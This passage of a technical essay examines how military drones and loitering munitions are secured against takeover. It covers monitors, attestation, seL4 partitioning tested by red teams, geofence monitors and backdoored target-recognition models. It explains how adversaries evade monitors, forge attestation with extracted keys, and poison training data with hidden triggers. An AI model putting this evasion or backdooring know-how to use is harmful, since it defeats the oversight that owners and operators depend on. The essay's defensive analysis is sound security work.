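The alarm rule determines how long detection takes and which attacks escape it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the alarm sounds when the differences within a window of 50 readings add up to 60 degrees. An attack that causes a difference of 3 degrees at each reading sets it off after 20 readings, but one that causes a difference of 1 degree never does, because the total within any window reaches only 50. The designer can lengthen the window, but then harmless differences also add up, such as those caused by a steady wind, a chipped propeller or a load heavier than the one used in the model.

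More recent detectors have the same weakness. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), detectors that rely on a drone's prediction errors miss a slow drift until it is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its own state.

If an adversary sends a munition to the wrong target with a forged command, or by corrupting the model that recognises its targets, the munition still obeys the laws of motion. Its expected and observed motion will agree, so the monitor will not flag the takeover. The monitor that Choi and colleagues built also runs as added code in the vehicle's own control software. An adversary who can rewrite that software can remove the monitor or make it always report a match.

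### Watching a robot's network traffic

A monitor can also watch network traffic. Suppose researchers train a neural network to distinguish a ground robot's normal traffic from its traffic when an adversary is intercepting and altering messages between the robot and its operator. Suppose also that in tests the neural network catches nearly all of these attacks and seldom raises a false alarm.

Such results would hold for the attacks that the detector had learned to recognise, but they do not predict how many future attacks it will catch. They would carry over to a new attack only if it changed the network traffic in a similar way, and an adversary who expects such a detector has good reason to choose an attack that does not. False satellite signals reach a robot's receiver without crossing its network. Altered software on the robot can send messages of the usual size, at the usual times and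 from the usual address.

Researchers could learn more by leaving a whole family of attacks out of the training data and testing the network on that family alone. A high score would suggest that the network had learned what normal traffic looks like. If the score fell sharply, the network had probably learned to recognize particular attack tools. Even with a high score, the test would cover only the attack families the researchers had thought of.

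### The limit on detection from behaviour

A better detector can close some of these gaps, but control theory shows that no detector can catch every attack. An adversary who knows a machine's model exactly, and who controls both its commands and its readings, can do harm while the readings follow the same probability distribution as those of a sound machine. Any monitor that relies on those readings will then raise the alarm exactly as often during an attack as when nothing is wrong, so the operator cannot use it to tell whether the machine is under attack.

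Weerakkody and colleagues show that watermarking does not remove this limit. Watermarking defeats a replayed recording because the recording cannot contain the current watermark. But some adversaries who know the model can keep their effect on the prediction errors independent of the controller's commands, so a watermark in those commands does not help detect them.

Few adversaries will fully meet these conditions. An attacker who has the model slightly wrong, or who misses one sensor, may leave errors that build up. The Natanz attackers probably came closer than most. Langner infers from the detail of the code that they must have tested it on a working cascade with real uranium gas. A weapon that a country builds in the hundreds may be easier to study than a secret plant, because an enemy who recovers one can take it apart and measure how it flies. Iran, for example, has had an RQ-170 drone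 to examine since 2011.

A monitor can therefore guarantee detection only if the adversary lacks control of a sensor, knowledge of a secret or an accurate model. One remedy is to add a source of readings the adversary does not control. If friendly radar tracks a munition, an operator can compare the track with the position the munition reports, and an adversary who has taken over the munition cannot alter both. This works only within friendly radar coverage, and loitering munitions often fly beyond it.

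Another remedy is to prevent the adversary from learning the model. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a *moving target*, an extra component attached to the machine and fitted with its own sensors. The component's behaviour keeps changing in a secret random sequence. The machine's ordinary motion affects the component, so an adversary who disturbs the machine also disturbs the component, and he cannot forge its readings without knowing the sequence.

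The test on the simulated water tanks used a false alarm rate of one in ten million. An adversary who knew only the general statistics of the sequence was easy to detect, but one who knew the sequence itself changed the water levels substantially without being detected. The sequence comes from a number called a seed, which the defender has to keep secret. On a weapon, the added component would have to store the seed, and an enemy who captured the weapon could try to extract it.

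## Mission attestation, or proof of what software a drone has run

Monitors that track a drone's motion can miss altered software, so the owner may also want to check the program itself. Remote attestation does this from a distance. Its simplest form checks only the stored program, and engineers have spent about a decade extending it to cover what the program did while running.

### A challenge, a fingerprint and a signature

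The usual exchange has four steps, which Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) set out in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*. With a ground station as the verifier and a drone as the prover, it goes as follows:

1. The ground station sends the drone a challenge, a number that it has never used before.
2. The drone's root of trust reads through the program memory and computes a fingerprint from the contents and the challenge. It signs the result with a secret key.
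3. The drone sends the signed report to the ground station.
4. The ground station checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the approved software should give.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a different program that gives the same number.

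The challenge stops an adversary from replaying an old report. If the report required no key, altered flight software could compute the right fingerprint from a saved copy of the approved program. The key helps only if the flight software cannot read it, so the root of trust usually needs its own hardware, either a separate security chip or a protected part of the main processor.

A fingerprint describes the memory only at the moment of measurement. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, a review by Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024) of 40 protocols for checking groups of devices, describes malware that knows when a check is due and erases itself beforehand. Some protocols therefore measure at random times generated from a secret that the malware cannot read. The clock also needs protection, because an adversary who can change it may get a healthy device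 to produce reports for future dates, then send them once the device is no longer healthy.

The last step also depends on the ground station's reference copy, so a corrupted recognition model that the owner has approved will pass.

### What a correct fingerprint misses

When one part of a program calls another, the processor stores the address at which it should resume. An adversary who exploits a flaw to overwrite that address can make the processor resume elsewhere in the approved program. By doing this repeatedly, the adversary can combine fragments of approved code into behaviour the programmers never intended. *RAP TRACK*, a paper on recording a program's path, points out that ordinary attestation does not detect this because the attack corrupts the program's execution without modifying its code.

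An adversary may succeed without diverting the program. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, reproduced an attack in which a message changed a setting in a drone's speed controller to an abnormal value. The software accepted the value without checking its range, and the drone would crash at its next turn. The stored code was intact and ran in a permitted order, but it used a wrong value.

One defence against diversion checks each jump on board and stops the program if the jump is not on a permitted list. But this leaves a distant owner with no evidence of what happened. *ENOLA* (2025) argues that a device in the field must also be able to demonstrate to a remote verifier how its program ran. *Control-flow attestation* does this by adding a signed record of the program's path through its code. Producing the record takes time, and many designs compute the necessary hashes in software,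 which according to *ENOLA* causes long delays on small processors.

A narrower method, called proof of execution, confirms that one chosen routine ran correctly and produced a particular result. A ground station could use it to check that a reported position came from the drone's genuine navigation routine. Earlier versions suspend all other work on the processor until the routine finishes, which could crash a drone that has to adjust its motors hundreds of times a second. Joia Neto and colleagues built a version that allows interruptions. It monitors each one for interference and reports where the routine stopped and for how long.

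Even this proof starts only when a sensor reading becomes digital data, so it does not catch spoofing.

### Recording a flight without stopping it

Wang and colleagues built a system called ARI to record a whole mission, much as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. They tested it mainly on ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones. During a test flight, ArduCopter produced more than 3.1 million control-flow events (branches, jumps or returns) a second. Its fastest loop runs 400 times a second, so each pass has 2.5 milliseconds. When the researchers used existing methods to record every event, the software took about six times as long to run (an overhead of 522 per cent). Many tasks missed their deadlines, and a drone in that state could not fly.

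A drone could record less by covering only the code that matters most, such as the attitude controller, which keeps the drone at the right angle. But other code may be able to interfere with it. Wang and colleagues describe an adversary who hijacks a delivery drone's sound-processing code and uses it to release the package in mid-flight, which a record of the attitude controller would not reveal.

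ARI therefore divides the software into compartments. When developers compile the autopilot, ARI assigns each function to one compartment and adds instructions that confine the function's jumps and memory accesses to that compartment's own addresses. Code that needs something outside its compartment has to go through a gateway, which records the crossing and the time. The developers write a policy that marks some compartments as critical, and ARI records the program's path only inside those.

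The record can be compact because the verifier has its own copy of the program. Inside a critical compartment, a yes-or-no branch takes one bit, and a jump with only one possible destination needs no entry. ARI combines the return addresses into a single running hash. The verifier then steps through its copy from the start, following the recorded branches. If a jump goes somewhere the program does not allow, or the hash comes out different, the drone's software did not follow the program.

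ARI also records the values of variables that the developers have marked as critical. These values exposed the abnormal speed setting, which a record of the path alone would not have shown. The verifier could see that the drone was no longer following its commands and trace the problem to the message that had changed the setting.

The times in the log help detect attacks that disturb a drone without diverting its code. In one test, the researchers made a minor task finish early on some cycles and on time on others, so that the navigation code sent its commands at irregular intervals. Enough irregularity can make a drone unstable. The navigation code's start and finish times in the log showed the irregularity.

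The overhead depended on how the researchers divided the software. With the attitude controller marked as critical, it was 10.7 per cent when they grouped code by the hardware it operates and 17.2 per cent when they grouped it by controller. They tested grouping by controller on a real four-rotor drone. Its 22 tasks took between 4 and 30 per cent longer, and their average times stayed within their limits, but the test could have missed an occasional overrun. The researchers did carry out a worst-case analysis for two medical devices, a syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator.

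### What the record depends on

ARI assumes that the adversary cannot bypass or modify the added instructions, and that the root of trust and the clock are secure. The boundaries between compartments consist of those added instructions, so a mistake in them could let hijacked code through. (Engineers on a DARPA helicopter project went further and proved mathematically that their software kept its parts separate.)

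An adversary may also control, undetected, a compartment that ARI does not measure, as long as its crossings into other compartments look normal. The owner of a weapon would therefore want to mark target recognition as critical so that ARI measures it. But a neural network usually runs much the same instructions whatever is in the picture, so an adversary who changed its weights could change its answer without changing those instructions. False sensor signals may leave traces in the timing or the recorded values, but ARI cannot confirm that a signal was false.

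How well ARI works depends heavily on the policy, and 21 developers tried writing policies to detect three kinds of attack. About 94 per cent of first attempts succeeded. The failures came mostly from people with no experience of robotic vehicles, all of whom succeeded on their second attempt. When the researchers then asked for policies with less overhead, average overhead fell from 41.6 to 10.6 per cent, mainly because the developers stopped recording things they did not need. These results suggest that ARI is easy to use, but the developers knew which attacks to look for and learned after each attempt whether they had succeeded. The owner of a weapon has neither advantage, and may reduce overhead by leaving out a compartment that an adversary later uses.

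### Why the check often comes after landing

With the 10.7 per cent arrangement, an hour's flight produced a 0.39-gigabyte log, about a third the size of a full record. Sending it continuously would take nearly 0.9 megabits a second. A munition on a long patrol may have no such link, and a steady transmission would help an enemy find it. The verifier is fast enough, since a workstation checked an hour's control flow in just under nine minutes. But when a drone has a poor connection, the verifier usually receives the log only after the mission.

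A late check is still useful for a reconnaissance drone that comes home. If its log shows that an adversary diverted the software, the owner can ground the drone and inspect others of the same type. A loitering munition that strikes its target destroys its log in the explosion, so the owner has only what it transmitted beforehand.

*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this delay by moving some of the checking on board. A jump may be legitimate at one point in a program and not at another. If two routines both call a third, for instance, the third should return only to the one that just called it. To catch every such error, a checker has to follow the program's whole path, which takes too long on a drone. ARTO divides the path into segments, checks them separately and stores the results. An autopilot repeats the same loops many times a second, so ARTO should already have checked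 most segments. The remote verifier still checks the complete path.

ARTO also protects critical variables by checking their values and whether the program reads them from a legitimate source. Zhao and colleagues report that, in tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, it stopped both attacks that divert code and attacks that alter data within the time limits. An adversary whose path through the code looks correct in each segment but not as a whole would still go undetected until the remote check.

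A drone that detects a diversion in flight has to respond to it. Li, Wang and Zhang note in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that protected programs commonly respond by crashing. That may be acceptable on an office computer, but a drone will fall if its autopilot stops. Their system, Gecko, tries to recover from the attack instead.

Onboard checks also need time on a busy processor. Designers of safety-critical machines normally reserve enough processor time for the worst case, which seldom happens. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Opportunistic Data Flow Integrity for Real-time Cyber-physical Systems*, propose using the spare time to check the program's data. This adds little overhead in normal running, but leaves the least time for checking when the processor is busiest, which on a weapon may well be during an attack.

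### Evidence that is too old, or a decision that comes too late

Even if a drone has a link and its report passes every check, the report describes the past, and the drone keeps moving while a person or program decides what to do. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a "contract", a rule that permits an action only if the evidence shows no tampering, is fresh enough, and leads to a decision while there is still time to act.

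The last two conditions each have a margin, measured in seconds:

response margin = time available for the decision − time the decision takes

freshness margin = greatest acceptable age − age of the evidence at the decision

The time available is the distance to the point where the action must happen, divided by the speed. This is an upper limit, because a real system also needs time to send and carry out the command.

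There are four possible outcomes. If the evidence shows tampering, the system refuses on integrity grounds. If there is no tampering but the freshness margin is negative, it refuses because the evidence is stale. If only the response margin is negative, it refuses because the decision is late. Otherwise it permits the action. An ordinary yes-or-no gate would give the same refusal for tampering as for lateness, and might accept stale evidence without flagging it. The reason for a refusal matters to a commander because tampering suggests a takeover, while stale evidence may mean only that the link was down.

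Somebody still has to choose the greatest acceptable age. In their experiment, Nikou and colleagues required evidence to be no older than the time left before the action. Apply this to a drone 450 m from its decision point and flying at 30 m/s. It has

450 ÷ 30 = 15 s

so the evidence may be at most 15 s old. If the latest evidence is 20 s old when the drone asks for permission, and the decision takes 2 s, the freshness margin is

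15 − (20 + 2) = −7 s

and the system refuses because the evidence is stale. The response margin is 15 − 2 = +13 s, so a faster decision would not have helped: even an instant one would have relied on evidence 5 s too old. If the evidence is 5 s old at the request, the freshness margin is

15 − (5 + 2) = +8 s

and the system permits the action.

Under this policy, the system reports every late decision as stale evidence if the evidence dates from before the request. Suppose that the drone's evidence is 1 s old at the request and the decision takes 16 s, which is 1 s too long. The evidence is then 17 s old, which is also over the limit, and the system reports stale evidence because it tests freshness before lateness. A commander who saw the refusal might order more frequent attestation when the problem was a slow network. The system would have reported the cause correctly with a fixed limit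 of 30 s, or if the ground station had obtained new evidence after the request, because that evidence could have been recent even though the decision was late.

The policy also accepts older evidence when the drone is far from its target. A drone 4.5 km away at the same speed has 150 s left, so evidence more than two minutes old would be acceptable. But the time an adversary needs to replace a program does not depend on the drone's distance from its target. Nikou and colleagues present the policy as one of several options and accept that a fixed limit would be equally valid. For a weapon, the owner could use the shorter of the two limits.

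### The road-traffic experiment

Nikou and colleagues tested the contract on road traffic, not on a weapon. In their scenario, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and asks a roadside unit for a green light. The unit checks the vehicle's identity. It also asks for the latest evidence about its own software, because an adversary who had compromised the unit could make it grant any request. This is the evidence that ages. The vehicle and the junction were simulated, but the security hardware was real.

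The researchers timed fifty decisions. Half took less than 0.42 s, and 95 per cent took less than about 0.56 s. They combined these times with four distances, three speeds and five ages of evidence, which gave 60 sets of conditions. They counted a set as usable if at least 95 per cent of the measured times satisfied the contract. When the unit produced new evidence every 2 s, 46 of the 60 sets were usable, compared with only 24 when it did so every 10 s, the longest gap the verifier allowed. When decisions took five times as long, with new evidence every 2 s, 27 sets were usable.

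The owner can change how often a device produces evidence with a setting, whereas faster decisions may need new hardware or a better network. The gap between reports also determines how early a vehicle has to ask:

minimum distance = speed × (decision time + age of the evidence at the request)

At 110 km/h, about the speed of the drone in the example, a vehicle must send its request from at least 78 m away if its evidence is 2 s old, and from at least 323 m away if it is 10 s old.

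These figures come from one junction and one set of equipment. The researchers calculated the ages of the evidence from the settings, because the verifier recorded times only to the nearest second. They also ran the verifier on the same machine as the software it was checking. This setup detected a modified file, but an adversary in full control of the machine could have ignored the verdict. On a weapon, the program that grants permission would have to run somewhere the adversary had not reached.

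Heavy network traffic raised the average decision time by 27 per cent. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only seven trials, but it suggests a way to attack the contract. An adversary who cannot forge evidence might slow the network until the system refuses a legitimate request. Refusing an ambulance a green light keeps the junction safe but delays the ambulance. Similarly, a munition that loses permission to strike will not hit the wrong target, but it will not protect the troops who called for it either.

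### When the link is lost

A drone that has lost its link receives no challenges. Some protocols therefore have the device measure its own software at times set by a protected clock and store the results until someone collects them. Once contact returns, the owner can check what software the drone held at each of those times. Until then, the owner's latest evidence keeps getting older. Under the policy in the example, a drone 15 s from its decision point could not regain permission to strike unless a new report got through.

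The owner also has to decide how to treat a munition that doesn't respond to a request for attestation. Ahmadi and colleagues found that some protocols treat an unresponsive device as compromised, while others list it separately as unresponsive. Under the first rule, an enemy with a jammer can make a whole fleet of uncompromised munitions count as compromised. The second rule avoids this but can leave a compromised munition undetected, because an adversary who controls the network can block every report that shows a problem, or delay the request for a report until the attack is over.

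### Checking a swarm

Munitions that fly together can check one another over short distances when none of them can contact the ground. They then depend on each other's data as well as each other's software. Abera, Bahmani and colleagues (2019) designed DIAT for such groups. When one drone sends another a position or a warning, DIAT lets the receiver verify that the sender's software produced and processed the data correctly.

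If every device in a large group checked every other, they would have little time for anything else. A single trusted device could do the checking, but an adversary would then concentrate on attacking it. *SADAN* (Abera, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) uses a jury instead. When one device detects something suspicious about another, it broadcasts an accusation to the whole network. The network picks a few devices at random, which each attest the accused device and then agree on a verdict. If the accusation is false, the jury automatically examines the accuser, which discourages an adversary from using accusations to remove sound devices.

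The jury's verdict depends on how many of its members the adversary controls. A jury needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f dishonest ones, so a jury of four can tolerate one and a jury of thirteen can tolerate four. If an adversary has taken over four munitions in a hypothetical swarm of 40, a jury of four has about a 4 per cent chance of including two or more of them, which is too many. A jury of thirteen can tolerate all four. If the adversary has taken over ten munitions, the chance of including too many rises to about 26 per cent for the jury of four and 16 per cent for the jury of thirteen. SADAN can be set to reach no verdict in such cases and elect a new jury, but each election takes time.

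The simulations of SADAN, based on connected cars, covered tens of thousands of devices. The design assumes that an adversary needs some time to compromise a device and cannot compromise more while a jury is at work. These assumptions may hold for cars of different makes, because a flaw in one make may be absent from another. But munitions of the same class usually share software, so an adversary with one working attack might take over much of the swarm before the first accusation.

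### When an enemy has the signing key

All of these methods rely on a secret key, which the weapon carries into enemy territory. Some protocols increase the risk by sharing keys among devices. In one that Ahmadi and colleagues describe, all the devices and the verifier share the same two keys, so an enemy who extracts them from one captured device can impersonate the entire group. If each munition has its own key, the enemy can impersonate only the one he captured.

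A few protocols are designed to detect the capture itself. They assume that an enemy must take a device offline for some minimum time to open it up, so each device has to report more often than that. If one stays silent for longer, the others treat it as captured. Alternatively, the group changes its secrets at short intervals, and a device that misses a change can no longer take part. In a war, a munition may also go silent because of jamming or because a hill blocks its signal, so the owner would exclude some uncompromised munitions too.

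In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed a physical attack on the protected parts of Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with access to the machine could extract attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that a verifier will accept, whatever software is running. AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no plans for a fix because, in its view, the protection need not withstand physical attacks.

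The attack targeted server memory, and drones often use much simpler processors, so it does not show that their keys are equally easy to extract. But an enemy who recovers a munition has physical access to it and plenty of time. If he extracts the key while the owner believes the munition is still on patrol, he can use another computer to send correctly signed reports that the munition is running approved software. The owner can stop accepting that key, but only after realising the munition is gone.

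## The DARPA helicopter and limits on what a takeover can reach

Attestation may reveal that an adversary has altered a drone's software, but the altered software can do harm until somebody acts on the report. Engineers can limit that harm in advance by dividing the software into parts, so that an adversary who takes over one part cannot reach the rest. DARPA funded a large trial of this idea between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, whose largest test aircraft was a helicopter.

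### Attacks on the Little Bird

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. HACMS researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter with a similar layout, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. A red team of professional hackers attacked the aircraft at the start of the programme and after each of its three phases.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, along with all the design documents and source code. The programme assumed that attackers had no physical access and that the hardware was correct. It concentrated on remote attacks because these can strike many vehicles at once.

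The original aircraft were easy to take over. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and flew it. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that taking over the Little Bird took less than an hour. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the team behind the helicopter's new operating system.

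The engineers left the quadcopter's camera software running on ordinary Linux, but in its own partition, and arranged the Little Bird's software similarly. In the hardest test, after the second phase, they gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks, the team had found no way out of the partition and no way to disrupt the flight of either aircraft. It destroyed the camera software completely during one quadcopter flight, but the quadcopter kept flying. When the Little Bird flew with its new software in July 2015, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

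The final flight took place in Arizona on 9 February 2017, again with a safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes the two attacks included in the flight. In one, a malicious device plugged in during maintenance carried a virus meant to disable the camera. The virus worked on the original software, but on the new software it could not leave the data recorder's partition.

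In the other attack, altered camera software simulated tampering by a supplier. In one mode, the Little Bird circles whatever point its camera is aimed at, and the altered software reported a point outside the permitted area. A separate monitor made the helicopter loiter before it could cross the boundary.

These two attacks are weaker evidence than the six-week assessments because the builders knew what attacks to expect, and Boeing, which had rebuilt the helicopter's software, also wrote the altered camera software.

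Quanta Magazine (2016) called key parts of the Little Bird's computer system "unhackable with existing technology". The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), was more cautious, crediting the builders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack but listing vulnerabilities that remained. Some were in communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope early on. Others arose because the specifications did not match what the designers wanted, or because non-experts misunderstood what the tools guaranteed. Cofer and colleagues also quote the red team's conclusion that the final assessment found no breach of isolation in the verified components. The two findings are compatible because the remaining weaknesses lay mostly in what the proofs did not cover.

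### What the proof establishes

The partitions on both aircraft depended on seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. A program running on seL4 can use something only if it holds a *capability* for it, a reference kept by the kernel that also lists what the program may do with it. If the camera software has no capability for the memory holding the encryption keys, it cannot read or change them.

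The developers wrote a specification of the kernel in formal logic and proved that the kernel's 10,000 lines of C code never do anything that the specification does not allow. In symbols,

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours allowed by the specification

They then proved that a kernel that meets the specification keeps programs apart. A program can change only the data that the system's access policy allows, and can never acquire more authority than the policy gives it. With a stricter configuration, it also cannot obtain another program's secrets without permission. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step.

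A red team can try only a limited number of attacks in six weeks, while the proof covers every sequence of actions a program could take, including attacks nobody has thought of. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the machine, so it holds for a real machine only where the model matches it.

Fisher and colleagues give an example from another verified program, the CompCert compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. A researcher who tested compilers with random programs found errors in CompCert too. The errors were in a part that its developer had not verified and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case where the verified part produced wrong code.

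### What it assumes

The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes and that the computer's startup code is correct. Some devices can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's usual protection. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the software that drives such a device must itself be verified, or a verified component must check its memory accesses. Otherwise, a compromised camera driver might overwrite another partition. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long another program takes to run.

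The complete proof of the seL4 kernel also seems not to have covered the version that flew on the helicopter. In 2018 the full set of proofs was current only for one family of ARM processors, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The Little Bird's mission computer used an Intel processor, which Boeing had installed because the old one lacked features that seL4 needed. The seL4 project still warns that not every proved property is available on every platform and configuration.

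Even a fully verified kernel will enforce a bad policy. A system the size of the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong setting could connect two partitions that should be separate. The HACMS team used tools that generated these settings from a diagram of the system, along with a proof that the two matched. But the team's argument that the diagram made the aircraft secure was partly informal. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* makes the general point that a verified kernel does not make a verified system, because isolation also depends on the system's design and on how it starts up.

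The proof also does not ensure that the data entering the system is true. The Little Bird's satellite receiver feeds the flight computer, which would process a false position the same way as a real one. The proof does not help if an adversary steals an operator's credentials, either. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, even a crash, because it would be a mistake to decide in advance what the legitimate user of a military drone may do.

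### Relying on part of an aircraft

Without separation, an operator who learns that an adversary has taken over the camera software has to doubt everything else on board. Rockwell Collins demonstrated this in April 2017 with a deliberately vulnerable version of the quadcopter. Attackers entered through the camera software, replaced the encryption keys, cut off the operator and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they crashed the camera software but could not reach the keys. The operator kept telemetry and control, and restarted the camera within seconds.

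Separation lets the operator decide which functions to rely on. Suppose a munition's designers put navigation, target recognition and the permission state in separate partitions. If the commander learns that an adversary has taken over target recognition, she can withdraw permission to strike and still rely on the munition to fly home. The recognition software cannot restore permission, because it has no capability to change the permission state.

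But she has to learn of the takeover first, and separation does not alert her to it. An adversary who wants to stay hidden will leave the camera working and send plausible pictures. Restarting the software may remove the adversary for a time, but it also brings back the flaw that let him in.

Partitions also have to exchange some data. The helicopter could circle what its camera was looking at only if its navigation software accepted directions from the camera software. The altered camera software could therefore steer the helicopter without breaking out of its partition. Separation alone would not have stopped the helicopter from leaving the permitted area, so it also needed a monitor.

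### A monitor with the power to override

*Run-time assurance* lets a complicated, unverified controller fly an aircraft under the supervision of a small, trusted monitor. The designers define a safe envelope, such as a range of speeds, heights and positions. Only if the aircraft is about to leave the envelope does the monitor override the controller and switch to a simple, safe action. On the Little Bird, the monitor enforced a *geofence*, a rectangular boundary on the map, and the safe action was to loiter.

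The monitor has to act early enough for the aircraft to stop. The distance that this takes is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

With invented figures of 30 m/s for speed, 1 s for reaction time and 3 m/s² for deceleration, the aircraft needs 30 + 150 = 180 m to stop. If the designers had wrongly assumed a deceleration of 4 m/s², the monitor would not intervene until the boundary was 142.5 m away, and the aircraft would overshoot it by 37.5 m.

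The red team found a similar error on one of the HACMS ground vehicles. Draper Laboratory reports that a poor model of deceleration made it possible to crash the vehicle into obstacles. The red team also got one of the aircraft to violate its geofence, which the laboratory attributes to the specification. Fisher and colleagues say that researchers had proved the Little Bird's geofence software correct. Whichever aircraft violated its geofence, such a proof shows only that software meets its specification, so it cannot reveal errors in the specification.

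A monitor also cannot catch a harmful choice inside the envelope. If the altered camera software had reported a false point within the permitted area, the Little Bird would have flown there and circled it, and the monitor would not have intervened. Similarly, a munition whose recognition software mistakes a bus for a tank may attack the bus while staying within its permitted speed, height and area. To prevent this, the monitor would have to tell buses from tanks, which would make it a second recognition system, no easier to verify than the first.

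Simple rules can still limit the damage. A monitor could block any strike that is near a hospital whose position it has stored, that comes after a set time, or that exceeds the munition's permitted number of attacks. The hospital rule works only if the munition's reading of its own position is accurate, so false satellite signals could defeat it.

### Later monitors and attestation

The Little Bird's monitor checked where the helicopter was going. *M2MON* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that instead sits between a vehicle's software and its sensors and motors. A processor usually operates such devices by reading and writing at particular memory addresses. M2MON intercepts these reads and writes and can block those that break its rules. It can also combine the sensor readings into its own position estimate, out of reach of the vehicle's other software.

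M2MON has fewer than 4,000 lines of code, so it is much easier to inspect than the whole operating system used in the test, which had about 3 million. It added 8.85 per cent to running time on a real vehicle. Khan and colleagues report that it defended against several attacks through software and through the physical world, but their tests don't show that it would stop attacks they did not try.

After HACMS, DARPA funded Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), in which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also took part. CASE brought attestation to unmanned aircraft. Attestation could help with two problems that separation leaves open. It can show the owner which partition is running altered software, and it can let an aircraft refuse commands from a ground station whose software has failed a check, even if the commands carry valid credentials. The check will not stop an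 adversary who has stolen those credentials and uses a ground station with unaltered software.

### How much code, and at what cost

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven, excluding nine spent on tools and methods. At thirteen person-years for 10,000 lines, writing and verifying the 87,000 lines of the Little Bird's original mission software would take about 113 person-years. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise engineers to verify only the parts on which everything else depends. Verified software can still run nearly as fast. Passing a message between programs took seL4 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 a similar unverified kernel took.

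By the end of HACMS, all of the quadcopter's software and most of the Little Bird's was new, according to Cofer and colleagues. But much of it had weaker guarantees than the kernel. The engineers wrote many components in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors but does not ensure that a program does the right thing. The helicopter's flight computer kept some of its old control code and a commercial operating system with no proof of correctness. The builders considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

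The seL4 team argues that systems like these can now cost less than traditional testing. This is the kernel developers' own estimate, and it depends on reusing a kernel whose verification is already paid for. A weapon maker that needed many new verified components would save much less.

DARPA says the HACMS tools are publicly available and have moved into parts of the US government, the defence industry and commercial firms. The seL4 project lists uses in many sectors. It also says that DARPA later challenged hackers at a gathering to steal the quadcopter, and they failed. These accounts show that people use the technology, but not how many fielded drones run a verified kernel or how much of their other software has a proof. Trustworthy Systems still describes verifying components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, as a plan.

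Target recognition may be the last part of a weapon to get such a proof, if it ever does. A proof checks software against a formal specification, and nobody has managed to write one that defines what a tank looks like in every picture.

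## Backdoors in the target-recognition model

Nobody can yet prove that a recognition model is correct, so its owner has to accept it based on tests. An adversary who can influence the model before testing can give it a backdoor that the tests are unlikely to reveal.

A model with a backdoor might tell tanks from trucks accurately in ordinary pictures but classify any tank with a certain white marking on its side as a truck. An enemy who knows this can paint the marking on his tanks on the morning of an attack, and munitions permitted to strike only tanks will fly past them. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives a similar example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* of a model that separates soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The feature that triggers the error has to be rare in normal use, or people would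 notice the mistakes.

### How a backdoor gets past the tests

A recognition model learns from labelled pictures, so mislabelled ones can teach it a false rule. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes a traffic-sign model whose training data include a few extra stop signs with yellow squares, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The model still learns to recognise ordinary signs, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

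Such examples can be very hard to find in a large collection. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, cite attacks that worked after an adversary tampered with only 0.005 per cent of the training data, equivalent to 50 pictures in a million. In some attacks, no single picture looks suspicious.

The owner often never sees the training data, because a supplier built the model. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its computers, can also directly alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Many developers start from a public model and train it further on their own pictures, and a backdoor in the public model can survive this training. Each later update gives an adversary another chance to insert a backdoor.

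Suppose the owner tests the tank model on 10,000 pictures, and it gets 96 per cent of them right, as a sound model would. If something like the marking appears by chance in one ordinary picture in a million, the test has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the marking would add one error to about 400 others.

Remote attestation does not detect a backdoor that was in the model before the owner approved it, because the munition carries exactly the approved file. It would detect only a model that an adversary swapped in later.

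There is little sign so far that adversaries are planting such backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that tests on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. How reassuring that is depends on how well the tests detect backdoors.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

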